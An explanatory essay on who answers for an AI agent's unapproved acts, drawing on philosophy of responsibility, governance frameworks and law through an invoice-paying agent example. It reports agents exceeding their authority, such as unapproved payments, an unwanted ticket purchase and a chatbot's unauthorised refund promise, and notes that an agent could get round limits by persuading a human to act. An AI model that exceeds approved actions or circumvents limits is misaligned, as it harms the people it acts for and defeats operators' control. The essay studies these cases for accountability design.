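# Answering for what an AI system does: operator answerability and limiting a system to approved acts

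## What does it mean to answer for an act nobody approved?

An AI agent is a computer system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems. It can send email, edit files, run code or pay bills, often taking many steps between human instructions. The operator is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may do. Operator answerability is the principle that the operator must answer for everything the agent does, including acts the operator never approved and would have refused. The principle often comes with a design requirement, here called the subset requirement, that the acts the agent can carry out be a subset of the acts the operator has approved.

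### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a woman who runs the accounts of a small company sets up an agent to pay the company's invoices. She allows it to pay only suppliers on a list she keeps, up to €500 per payment and €2,000 per day. One night, while she is asleep, it pays €480 to a supplier who is not on the list. She had not approved any payment to that supplier. The payment was within both limits, so the only thing wrong with it was the payee.

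Her rule is a standing approval, which permits a class of payments in advance. If she had looked at this invoice and agreed to pay it, that would have been a per-act approval, and the same €480 payment to the same supplier would have been authorized. Most delegation relies on standing approvals. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a paper on delegating to AI agents, points out that institutions already ratify rules rather than every action, and proposes the same for agents. Under this proposal, an agent acts alone inside the boundary set by the rules, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains beyond it.

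The approved set is everything she has permitted by either route. It has to cover sequences of acts as well as single ones, because some limits can be broken only by several acts together. Five payments of €480 to listed suppliers are each under the €500 limit, but the fifth brings the day's total to €2,400.

An agent can draft a payment order to anyone, but the draft is only a proposal until it has an effect outside the agent, when it becomes an enacted act. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) places this change at the point where the model's output reaches a mechanism that holds credentials or commits transactions, and adds that the final action may differ materially from the request or plan behind it. The night payment was an excess act, meaning an enacted act outside the approved set. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls much the same thing "unauthorised actions"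 in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance for organisations deploying agents.

The invoice agent could make an unapproved payment if its instructions limited it to a list of suppliers but its bank login let it pay anybody. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates what an agent is technically capable of, the role somebody has assigned it, and the authority that its principal (the party it acts for) has declared. A model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to place an order. IMDA's term "action-space" combines permission and capability, since it means the range of actions an agent "is permitted to take", as determined by its tools and the transactions it can execute.

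Capability in this sense depends on tools, credentials and surroundings as well as on the model, so the operator can reduce it without changing the model. Operators usually do this with an enforcement point, a component outside the model that every act must pass before it takes effect. Erik P, in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body, states the rule for such a component as "no credential, no action". For the invoice agent, it could be a small payment service that alone holds the bank login and refuses any payee who is not on the list. The agent could still draft orders to other payees, but no money would move. Even this component can't prevent some events, and the bank might, for instance, process one valid order twice. These uncontrollable events limit what anyone can guarantee.

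### Who answers, for what, and how

Most writers on the subject say "accountability" rather than "answerability", the term used in this principle, and they mean many things by it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions. The paper adopts a workable division from the health care literature: the locus (who has to answer), the domain (what they answer for) and the procedures.

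Here the operator answers for the payment, even though the agent made it. By the definition Kun (2025) uses in *Can AI be Accountable?*, someone is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information from them, discuss it with them and sanction them. Kun argues that too much of today's AI fails on all three. The directors could ask the invoice agent why it paid, and it would produce some text, but they could hardly fine it. Cranefield and Oren want software to take part in such exchanges, but people are still in charge in their example. Robots on an earthquake relief mission explain a late delivery to a human operator, who orders more mapping flights and postpones maintenance to make room for them. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician. The operator's answerability doesn't excuse other parties.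 The firm that sold the invoice agent may also have to answer, especially to the operator.

If the operator answers only for what she approved, the €480 falls outside her domain and possibly outside everyone's. But Lindberg, one of the scholars in Cranefield and Oren's survey, ties the domain to the power that one party has handed to another. On that reading, she answers to the company's directors for the use of the company's bank account, since that is what they entrusted to her. She passed part of that power to an agent under a rule she made, but the directors never agreed that this rule would also limit what she answers to them for. So an act that nobody approved can still fall within her domain. Definitions alone can't settle whether it is fair to include things she neither chose nor foresaw, which is a moral question.

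Cranefield and Oren take a three-phase procedure from Schillemans. In the information phase, she tells the directors which invoice and payee were involved, what rule was in force and what the logs record. In the debating phase, they question her, and the awkward question will probably be why the bank login allowed payments to anyone at all. In the third phase, they judge the case. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, adds that a forum needs standards to judge by. Her own €500 rule can't be the only standard, because the directors also want to know whether a careful person would have set the agent up this way. The possible remedies, which Cranefield and Oren take from Gibbons, are redress, sanctions, compensation and a guarantee that the failure won't recur. With €480 at stake, the directors would likely want only the money back and a fix.

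She may owe answers to others as well, because answerability extends to anyone with a legitimate claim in the work. An auditor who finds a payment with no matching supplier has such a claim. If the agent paid a forged copy of a listed supplier's invoice, the real supplier is still waiting for its money and can ask why. The unlisted recipient has a weaker claim, perhaps only to an explanation when she asks for the €480 back.

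### Answering without being at fault

It is easy to hear "she must answer for it" as "she did wrong" or "she must pay". Neither follows.

A person can also help cause something without having to answer for it. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from Dubnick about a bus passenger who leaves the seat between two strangers free, and the strangers then meet and marry. The passenger helped bring about the marriage, but nobody calls him to account for it. Causation still matters. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, holds that an answerability relationship should be based on either causing the condition in question or being morally culpable for it. The operator, unlike a colleague in the next office, meets the causal test because she put the agent to work with that login.

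The operator answers for the act first, and blame comes later, if at all. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of how people oversee agents, treats answerability as an obligation to explain and justify. The responsible person is presumptively open to blame unless she can justify or excuse what happened. If the operator had tested the agent for months and the forged invoice would have fooled any clerk, she may have a good excuse, but she still has to give it as part of answering for what happened.

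Liability is legal exposure to damages or punishment. McDonough, in *The Accountability Gap in Agentic AI*, observes that contracts, indemnities and insurance can shift liability, but the duty to answer stays with a named person. Even if an insurer refunded the €480, the directors could still ask their questions.

The duty to repair can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The company still owes the real supplier money because of the invoice, whoever was at fault that night. Repair and accountability are less cleanly separated in the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of that intergovernmental organisation's principles for AI, where accountability also implies acting to ensure a better outcome after a bad one. Answerability in the narrow sense is just the duty to explain an act to those entitled to ask, and to respond to them. It demands less than blame or liability, which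 is partly why it can plausibly cover every act an agent performs.

### Why she would want unapproved acts to be impossible

For a payment inside her rules, the operator already has an answer, which is that she approved payments of that sort and had reasons for doing so. For the €480, she can explain why the agent was able to make the payment, but not why it was a good one. With an unrestricted bank login, there is no natural limit to payments of this kind, since the agent can send any sum in the account to any payee. If she restricts the agent to what she has approved, she has to answer only for approvals she wrote herself. She can also give the directors a better guarantee against recurrence, because "The payment service now refuses anyone off the list" is a better reply than "I have reworded the instructions".

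This is a practical reason. Answering for every act doesn't mean that excess acts must be impossible. Each one may have consequences for her, and she can weigh those against the drawbacks of a strict limit. For example, an agent that can pay only people on the list can't pay an unlisted plumber who comes out at midnight for a burst pipe. She might prefer a looser agent, an alert on her phone and an insurance policy. That seems defensible with €480 at stake, but much less so with €480,000 and no way to reverse the payment. Someone who answers to nobody may also want the limit, simply to keep her own money.

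The case for the subset requirement is strongest where the operator can state her approvals in a form a machine can check. A few lines of code can check whether a payee is on a list, but not whether an invoice is reasonable. Kroll describes two long-standing approaches in engineering: guaranteeing beforehand that a system complies with a formal policy, and keeping records for audit afterwards. Engineers mostly take the first, which Kroll considers insufficient where the rules are very complex, contested or in need of interpretation. An operator who relies on judgement will therefore need the records whatever else she does.

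A strict duty to answer can also backfire. Cranefield and Oren report that March and Olsen noted that people who know they may have to account for themselves become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. An operator under such a duty might restrict the agent so much that it was hardly worth running.

Limiting an agent to approved acts doesn't relieve its operator of the duty to answer for what it does. If the agent pays an approved supplier twice for one delivery, both payments can fall within the approved set, but the operator still has to explain the second. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, similarly holds that the system can determine whether an agent may initiate a class of operation but cannot transfer final responsibility for a fund transfer to an automated executor.

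### The two ideas side by side

In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that covers both answerability and limiting a system to approved acts. They want at least one human entity (a person, a company or another legal entity, but not an AI system alone) to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes, so that somebody has a reason to take precautions. They imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Each party can blame the others, because the model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made the purchases herself, and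 the airline could have insisted on human consent.

One of the paper's seven practices is limiting an agent's action-space. Users would authorise high-stakes actions themselves, deployers would rule some actions out entirely, and agents would time out until a human renewed their authority. Shavit and colleagues also recognised that an agent may get round such limits by emailing a person and persuading them to take the action. If the invoice agent had no access to the bank, it could write to a junior colleague and ask them to send the €480 manually.

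The paper connects accountability and hard limits most directly in its discussion of lost control. Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers, deployers and users might develop stronger methods of control if they knew how far they would be accountable for harms even after control was lost. This is the operator's practical reason again, applied to the worst case. However, both parts are narrower than the principle and the requirement here, because the accountability covers direct harms rather than every act, and the hard limits cover some actions rather than all unapproved ones. The paper also explicitly makes no strong recommendation on how to structure accountability.

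Singapore's framework goes further on answerability. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, calls humans "ultimately accountable" and gives making a payment as an example of what an agent might do. IMDA's text makes deploying organisations and human overseers accountable for agents' behaviours and actions, whether or not harm results. It also recommends giving agents only the tools and data each task needs, and requiring human approval before irreversible steps such as payments. It states that some residual risk always remains, and that the organisation has to decide whether it can tolerate that risk. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework is still organised around four core dimensions after its update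 of 20 May 2026.

Later writing connects answerability more closely with limits on what a system may do. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agentic systems, argues that accountable humans must decide in advance which actions need review and which decisions they must not delegate, because the agent can't be the one to settle that while it runs. McDonough argues most bluntly, in an undated white paper, that an organisation can delegate execution but never accountability, and should therefore scope an agent's authority, set its limits and keep records. That argument is mostly an analogy with how organisations delegate to employees, so it is better evidence that people hold the idea than that the idea is right. No single author seems to have originated the pairing. Kroll had already discussed answerability alongside guarantees of compliance in 2020, and McDonough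 regards the mechanics of delegation as ancient.

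## Why should a person answer for what they neither chose nor foresaw?

The woman with the invoice agent didn't choose the unlisted supplier, and she learned of the payment only after it had gone through. Under most theories of moral responsibility, she wouldn't be responsible, because responsibility requires some control over the outcome and some knowledge of what one is bringing about. She seems to have had neither when the €480 left the account.

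### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this difficulty the responsibility gap in 2004. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), retells one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns how to shorten waiting times. Its makers may be able to prove that the algorithm will eventually settle on some optimal pattern, but they can't predict or control what a particular lift will do at a particular moment, because the system changes its own rules while it runs. A language-model agent doesn't usually rewrite itself on the job, but its operator similarly can't work out from the instructions what it will do with an invoice unlike any she tested.

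Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in 2007. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) quotes his example, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. Nothing malfunctioned and nobody miscommunicated the orders. A human pilot would face a war-crimes charge, but it is hard to say who should face one here. Neither the programmers nor the officer who launched the aircraft chose the target, and punishing a machine that can't suffer is pointless. Sparrow thought the gap serious enough to justify a ban on such weapons.

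A gap in this sense means that nobody is responsible, not just that we don't know who is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates the difference with dropped chewing gum. Someone who steps in it may never find out who dropped it, but whoever did deserves a reprimand. Matthias and Sparrow claim that in their cases no such person exists.

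### A lorry driver who did nothing wrong

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argues against the idea of a responsibility gap using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the example to study the driver's feelings, particularly the regret of having caused the accident rather than merely seen it, but Kiener asks what the driver owes.

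In the abstract of a talk, *The Scope of Moral Responsibility* (Kent Ethics Seminars, 2022), Kiener rejects the usual verdict that the driver isn't morally responsible. The reasons Kiener lists for that verdict are that the driver couldn't have foreseen the accident, couldn't prevent it when it happened, and did nothing else wrong. But suppose the driver tells the parents that it was bad luck and has nothing to do with him. Most people would find that appalling, though not if a bystander said it.

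In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), Kiener calls the puzzle the Lorry Driver Paradox. It consists of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. His arguments suggest that the claims are roughly these: the driver owes the parents an answer, people owe answers of that kind only for what they are responsible for, and nobody is responsible for harm they caused through no fault of their own. Kiener rejects the third claim and replaces it with what he calls strict moral answerability, which is also the central idea of a later book, Kiener (2025).

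According to Kiener, a person is morally answerable for a harm if he caused it (the causation clause) and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type (the obligation clause). Together these clauses are sufficient, and neither requires fault. Every driver has to guard against hitting pedestrians, so a driver who hits one must answer for it even if he kept to the speed limit, checked his brakes and watched the road.

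Answering here means giving one's reasons, whereas a witness only reports what happened. The driver explains what he was doing and why, describes the precautions he took, and assures the parents that he takes their child's rights seriously. His answer can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and failed. Even if the parents already know that he was blameless, Kiener thinks he still owes it to them to tell them himself.

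The argument for this builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after somebody fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and couldn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Kiener adapts this to the driver, who did everything his obligation asked of him and so didn't breach it, but whose precautions failed to achieve their purpose. If the driver simply dismissed the death, he would add an insult to it, which Kiener calls "expressive harm". By answering, he treats the parents as people who have a claim on him.

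Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. He offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what people expect of the driver, but a simpler explanation is that anybody with useful knowledge should be kind to bereaved parents. That would explain why the parents should get the facts, but not why the driver would still owe them something after a witness had given a full and kind statement, and on this point Kiener seems right. The case is most persuasive where somebody has died. The same reaction is much weaker when €480 has been misdirected, but the real supplier, still waiting for its money, could reasonably resent an operator who replied only that the agent did it.

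### Too many people to ask

In one of Kiener's self-driving car examples, Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when its sensors detect a clear road, and Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors misread a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, the car accelerates, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

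Kiener holds that a causal contribution satisfies the causation clause. Following the philosopher Zimmerman, he also rejects the picture of responsibility as a pie, in which each person's slice shrinks as more people join in. Carol and Dan are both answerable, because the involvement of others doesn't excuse anybody. The size of a contribution can affect how strong the duty to answer is and whom the victims should approach first, but it can't cancel the duty. Under the obligation clause, everybody who builds or uses the car has to guard against crashes and has further duties that depend on their role. Engineers, for instance, have to build in fail-safes, and users have to stay alert and keep within the prescribed limits.

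Kiener finds many people responsible where Matthias found nobody. He calls this responsibility abundance and sees it as a problem, because nobody has the means to question all of those people, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

In the invoice case, the crowd would include the firm that sold the agent, the developer of the model and the woman. She clearly belongs in it, because she started the agent and because whoever runs a company's accounts has to guard against payments to the wrong people.

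However, Kiener's condition covers only harm of a type that the person had to guard against, whereas operator answerability covers every act. Suppose the agent pays a genuine bill from an unlisted plumber who did good work at a fair price. Nobody is worse off, so strict moral answerability gives the directors no claim. They can still ask her about the payment, because they entrusted the account to her. For harmless excess acts, the duty to answer comes only from that entrustment. If a man's agent harmlessly overspends the man's own savings, he may owe nobody an answer on either ground.

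### Signing for the machine in advance

When many people are involved, one way to settle who answers for the outcome is for someone to volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing, such as a commander, could accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if that agreement is the person's only causal link to what the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The commander accepts blame and punishment before anyone knows what will happen.

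Champagne and Tonkens (2023) extend the proposal to all robots and support it with two scenarios. In one, a robot goes on a killing spree and a mob turns on a bystander who had nothing to do with it. In the other, the mob turns on the person who switched the robot on, after she had publicly promised to answer for it. The mob's anger is far easier to justify in the second scenario. They also think blank checks are a deterrent, because if nobody may activate a robot until someone vouches for it, a robot that nobody dares to vouch for stays switched off.

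The first of Kiener's two objections is that blame is a response to some fault in the person. If the commander was at fault, perhaps because she launched a weapon she had good reason to distrust, she deserves blame whether or not she signed anything. If she took every care, her signature can't make blame appropriate, just as people can't make themselves worthy of hatred by announcing that they are.

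Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to criminal law, where some offences need no proof of fault. Kiener's second objection is that such offences are mostly minor, carry little stigma, and normally burden whoever gains most from the risky activity. None of that fits a commander accused of killing civilians. Her consent would make the arrangement fairer if it gave her real control, but she consents only once, when she takes up the post, without knowing what she will be liable for. Deciding case by case would give her more control, but she could then refuse, which would again leave no one responsible.

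Champagne and Tonkens answer the first objection by arguing that the commander is closer to the harm than the objection suggests. The robot couldn't have acted unless someone vouched for it, so she made the harm possible by doing so. They hold that this kind of indirect fault, freely accepted, is enough for blame. Kiener can accept that this connects her to the harm, but the connection doesn't make a careful decision faulty.

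Kiener keeps the idea of stepping forward, but the person now takes on answerability for the harm. Somebody involved in developing or using a system can do this by declaring himself answerable, either before or after the harm occurs. Kiener models this on promising. A promise gives the other party a claim that she didn't have before, and it is good for people to be able to hold such claims. A victim likewise has an interest in being owed an explanation, which is worth more to her than one given as a favour.

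Champagne and Tonkens call taking responsibility after the harm martyrdom, and compare it to a Hollywood celebrity asking to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur. The comparison fails because Kiener's rule already excludes people who had no part in the harm, and answering for a harm doesn't mean going to jail. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that there may be no volunteers after a disaster, and that someone who volunteers only then hasn't deterred anything. Kiener concedes that the responsibility gap stays partly open if taking responsibility is optional, and he would allow answerability to be a condition of taking certain posts. Both sides now agree that the holders of those posts should commit in advance, but they disagree about what the holders commit to.

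By 2024 Kiener had also found a different use for the declaration. If the whole crowd is already answerable, a volunteer can give others permission to direct their questions to her, so they no longer act unjustly by singling her out. This answers critics who had objected that nobody can create responsibility by announcing it, because the volunteer doesn't have to create any. An operator who puts her name to an agent before switching it on could give the same permission.

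### An answer that can succeed

Kiener credits Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, with the idea that a duty to answer can be strict, meaning that it doesn't require proof of fault. Duff distinguishes being responsible for something, in the sense of having to answer for it, from being liable for it. Someone with a good answer, such as a justification or an excuse, is responsible but not liable. Liability can also be strict, as it is in some areas of law. An operator who is strictly liable has to pay or be punished even if she can show that she was careful.

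An operator's precautions help her more under strict answerability than under strict liability. If she is strictly answerable for a harm, evidence that she took due care makes up most of a good answer and may clear her of blame. If she is strictly liable, that evidence makes no difference once the harm has happened, so her precautions help her only by making harm less likely.

### Is it fair without control?

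Someone who had no control over an act may feel that even a request for an explanation treats her as a suspect. The philosopher David Shoemaker's theory would support her. As Kiener reports it, a person is answerable only for what reflects the quality of her judgement. An outcome does so if she still endorses her reasons for the action, or if it makes sense for her to look back at her decision and change something. Since the lorry driver has no reason to drive differently in future, Shoemaker holds that he isn't answerable. Many operators would be answerable on this test. The woman with the invoice agent, for example, can look back at the unrestricted login, and it makes sense for her to change it.

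*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* more directly challenges the idea that responsibility requires control. In its example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He couldn't steer during the seizure, but he knew about the risk, weighed it and chose to drive, which is enough to make him a candidate for punishment. The chapter treats the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car in the same way, because they know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen, though they can't predict which one will.

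The invoice agent fits this pattern well, since a payment to the wrong party is about the first thing anyone would expect to go wrong. But Williams's driver, unlike the driver with epilepsy, had no warning. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Kiener's view covers some of those cases, because a person can have a duty to guard against a type of harm without being able to foresee the particular accident. In those cases, it requires the person only to answer, which makes the lack of control much easier to accept. Answering can still be a burden, since an inquiry takes time and can damage a person's reputation even when it clears them.

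### The nearest worker

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

Champagne and Tonkens open their paper with a case that raises this worry. In 2018, a self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors later charged Rafaela Vasquez, who had been behind the wheel streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Vasquez may well have been at fault, but someone else had designed her job, which was to watch a car drive itself and take over at short notice. Charging her doesn't hold anyone responsible for that decision.

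It helps a little that many people can be answerable for the same harm, because one worker's answer then doesn't close the matter. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in March 1987, nearly 200 people died. The assistant boatman had gone to sleep with the doors open, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* lists several other causes: nobody had checked the doors, the ship was unstable, the bulkheads on the car deck weren't watertight, and there were no lights in the captain's cabin.

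Still, even when many people could answer for a harm, a forum may question only the nearest person because that is easiest. One of Kiener's own cases has a similar result. Dan's settings make a car speed up and crash, but if they hadn't, a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have made it speed up anyway. Kiener concludes that only Dan, the user, has to answer for the crash, since Carol's system never came into play. He may be right about the causation, but a sensible inquiry would also question Carol.

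A better defence against Elish's objection is to define the operator as whoever decides what the agent may do. Suppose a company's directors buy the agent, give it the login and tell a night clerk to keep an eye on it. The company is then the operator, and the clerk answers only for how she kept watch. That should hold even if she agreed to more in order to keep her job. Champagne and Tonkens call people in her position "voluntold". They think it unjust to make someone answerable in advance without her consent, although they accept duties that come openly with a post. But a duty to answer for the agent is fair only if it comes with authority over it. The danger is that a company will write that duty into the job description of someone who has no say over the login, making her a crumple zone even though she signed the contract.

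### Is there anything to answer for?

The driver has something to answer for even if he did nothing wrong. In *Strict Moral Answerability*, Kiener responds to a stronger objection than the driver's innocence, namely that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. That objection is natural enough, because to answer for something is to give one's reasons for it, and the driver had no reason for hitting the child. But he did have reasons for being on that road at that speed, and the accident gives the parents a right to ask about them.

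The operator's answers can be useful even if she turns out not to be at fault. At the start of an inquiry, nobody knows whether she was careless, and the directors question her to find out. They may discover that she meant to restrict the login in March and never did, in which case she may be to blame after all. If not, they still have an account of the safeguards and a chance to improve them. The worry that answers will be empty applies more to people with less involvement. An engineer who wrote one component among thousands, and has never heard of the payment, has very little to tell the supplier. Kiener insists that even a minute contribution leaves a duty to answer. That may be so, but the duty isn't worth much if nobody would bother to ask, which is a reason to question the operator first.

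### If there was never a gap

Some philosophers think the debate over responsibility gaps starts from a mistake. According to Champagne, Daniel Tigard denies that such gaps exist, while Peter Königs allows that they may arise but doesn't find them worrying. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives two reasons not to worry even if gaps do arise. A programmer can often stop a mistake from recurring even if there is nobody to punish, and a funeral can affirm a dead soldier's worth even if there is no culprit. Champagne's reply to Königs turns the dispute into one mostly about the word "gap", which Champagne takes to mean something bad by definition, as "calamity" does. Königs had already answered that if the word means that, there are no gaps.

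Operator answerability doesn't depend on whether there is a responsibility gap. If there was never a gap, somebody was responsible on ordinary grounds all along, and the operator is an obvious candidate. The objection is a bigger problem for blank checks, which Champagne and Tonkens designed to fill a gap. Champagne also limits the gap to machines with a strict, free-will-like autonomy, whose particular decisions have no causal link to their makers, and he holds that nobody has built one yet. By that standard, the invoice agent is a complicated tool, because it gets its instructions, tools and login from its operator.

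One could still object that answerability leaves nobody to blame. Kiener replies that the absence of something is a gap only if we need it, and nobody complains that no human is responsible for the movements of the planets. He doesn't see what blame would add once people reliably answer to one another for what their systems do, except where their answers reveal fault. This seems to dismiss the objection too quickly in a case like Sparrow's bombing. The families of the dead soldiers may want condemnation, which an explanation from a blameless officer won't give them, although their wanting it doesn't show that anyone is to blame.

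### Explaining first, blame only for fault

The duty is defensible as a duty to explain and respond, but not as a duty to bear blame whatever happened, because nobody has shown how a signature could make a careful person blameworthy. An operator may still deserve blame for an excess act, but only if her answer, or the inquiry around it, reveals a fault.

The blank check proposal still contains a rule worth keeping, that nobody switches the system on until a particular person has signed for it. An organisation could adopt that rule but have her accept only answerability, not punishment. This would weaken the deterrence Champagne and Tonkens want, since a person who activates the system expecting only questions may take bigger risks than one who expects punishment. Liability for damages could restore some of that deterrence.

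## How far does the law hold operators to this?

Courts and legislators mostly refuse to let an operator escape liability by blaming the agent, but they seldom hold her liable for everything it does. A claimant normally has to prove something more, such as carelessness, a defect, a broken contract or a guilty state of mind. Liability is therefore far narrower than a duty to answer for every act, and harder to establish than strict answerability, which requires no fault.

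### The defence that California removed

The plainest rule is California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, often called AB 316 after its bill number. It has three short clauses and has been in force since 1 January 2026.

Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A language-model agent clearly fits, and a spam filter probably does too. The definition says that such systems may vary in their level of autonomy but sets no minimum, so there is little point in arguing over how independent a system was.

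Under clause (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not assert that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the developer of the model, a firm that adapted it and the operator who ran it. The defence might otherwise have had some basis in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, because a third party's independent act can break the causal chain between one person's carelessness and the harm. If a mechanic leaves a customer's car unlocked and a thief runs somebody over with it, the thief's act may relieve the mechanic of liability. Clause (b) stops an operator from making the same argument about her agent's acts.

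The clause doesn't create a new claim, so the plaintiff still needs an existing one, most often negligence. In *Panel*, a news report on a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion, Keith (2026) lists what negligence generally requires: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. A negligence claim fails if the plaintiff can't show that the operator was careless, even though the operator isn't allowed to blame the AI.

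Clause (c) keeps two groups of defences. The first is any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability. An operator can still show that the bank caused a loss by processing a valid order twice. She can also argue that no reasonable person would have expected harm of this kind, which could let her make the barred excuse in other words. "The agent did it on its own" is a different claim from "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do it", but the same evidence may support both, such as months of clean tests and instructions that forbade the act, followed by a sudden departure from them. A court would have to consider that evidence when deciding whether the harm was foreseeable, but ignore it as support for the claim that the agent acted on its own.

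Whether an operator is liable will depend largely on how broadly courts describe the event. A payment to the wrong party was easy to expect, even if this particular one wasn't. Courts in negligence cases usually look at the general kind of harm, which helps plaintiffs.

The second group is evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The operator can point to the firm that sold her the agent, to a forger, or to the plaintiff. She presumably can't assign a share of the fault to the agent, because it isn't a person or, on an ordinary reading, an entity. Under a separate California rule from 1986, several defendants at fault can each owe all of a plaintiff's economic loss, but each owes only its own share of compensation for things like pain and distress. So when the loss is a sum of money, blaming other defendants may affect who ultimately bears the cost more than whether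 the plaintiff gets paid.

### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

The best-known case on the excuse is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund him. The chatbot's promise was a small excess act, because Air Canada had never approved it.

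Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's article for business clients, recounts Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was basically a separate entity, responsible for its own bad answer. The tribunal rejected this. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees.

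He won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, which requires fault. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly would have had a better case, even if the chatbot had given the same wrong answer.

The decision also has little formal weight. It came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that hears small claims of up to C$5,000 and whose decisions don't bind any court. Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. They probably will reject the "separate entity" argument, which had very little merit. But the case is weak evidence of how courts would decide harder ones, in which an agent moves money or breaks into a system against explicit instructions.

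### If the agent were a clerk

Suppose the woman had hired a night clerk to pay the invoices. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long had rules for clerks who exceed their authority. American lawyers usually cite these rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary by the American Law Institute.

Apparent authority protects outsiders. The clerk may buy only from listed suppliers, but he orders €480 of printer paper from a new one, using the company's purchasing address and the job title it gave him. The supplier has never seen the list. If the company's own conduct leads the supplier to reasonably believe that the clerk may place the order, the order binds the company. An operator's private limits therefore don't protect her against an outsider who couldn't have known of them, even if the contract is well outside the approved set.

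A company can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the clerk calls out an unlisted plumber at midnight, and next morning the directors learn all the material facts and accept the repair, the law treats the job as authorised from the start. The directors can't then keep the repair and refuse to pay for it. Ratification amounts to late approval of a single act, and the directors can still ask why the clerk was able to call out the plumber.

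A different rule covers harm to outsiders. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if it chose, trained and supervised them with care. In *Joel v Morison*, an English case of 1834 about a pedestrian struck by a cart, the judge said that a master is liable when his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not when the servant is on "a frolic of his own". Disobeying an instruction doesn't by itself take an employee outside the scope of employment, so a clerk who ignores the supplier list while trying to get the bills paid is still doing his job. Under the Restatement, an employee leaves that scope when he starts on a course of his own that he doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

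None of this applies neatly to software. As Dickinson Wright explains, the Restatement classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The firm concludes that a company can't claim its AI agent went off on a frolic, because the agent is only a tool the company uses. That seems right, and the frolic test would also be hard to apply to software because it depends on what the employee intended.

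Classifying an AI system as a tool defeats the excuse that the AI did it, but it doesn't make the operator automatically liable, as an employer is for its employees. An employer pays for a clerk's carelessness even if it wasn't careless itself, while the user of a tool that goes wrong normally pays only if she was careless. A company that replaces an error-prone clerk with an equally error-prone program could therefore be less liable than before, unless courts extend the employer's rule by analogy.

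A clerk who exceeds his authority also owes his employer compensation, and he may owe it to an outsider who relied on his claim to have that authority. Software has no money to compensate anyone, so whoever suffers either loss bears it unless it passes to another person.

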